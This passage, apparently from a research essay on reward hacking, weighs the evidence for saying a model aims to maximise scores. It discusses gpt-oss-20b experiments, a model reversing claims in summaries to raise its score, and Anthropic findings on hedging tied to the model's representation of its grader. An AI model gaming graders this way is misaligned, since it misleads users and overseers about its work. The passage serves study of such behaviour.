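Describing the model as aiming for high scores also needs evidence, because the description makes predictions that can fail. A model with a general aim to maximise scores should game very different tasks, and the experiments with gpt-oss-20b fit that prediction poorly. If a model reverses claims in summaries to raise its score, it should do so less often when it expects the grader to check claims. Without evidence of that, it is more accurate to say that training selected the text than that the model intended the change. The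 case for attributing an aim to the model is somewhat better for the hedges in Anthropic's experiment, because they became rarer when researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader.
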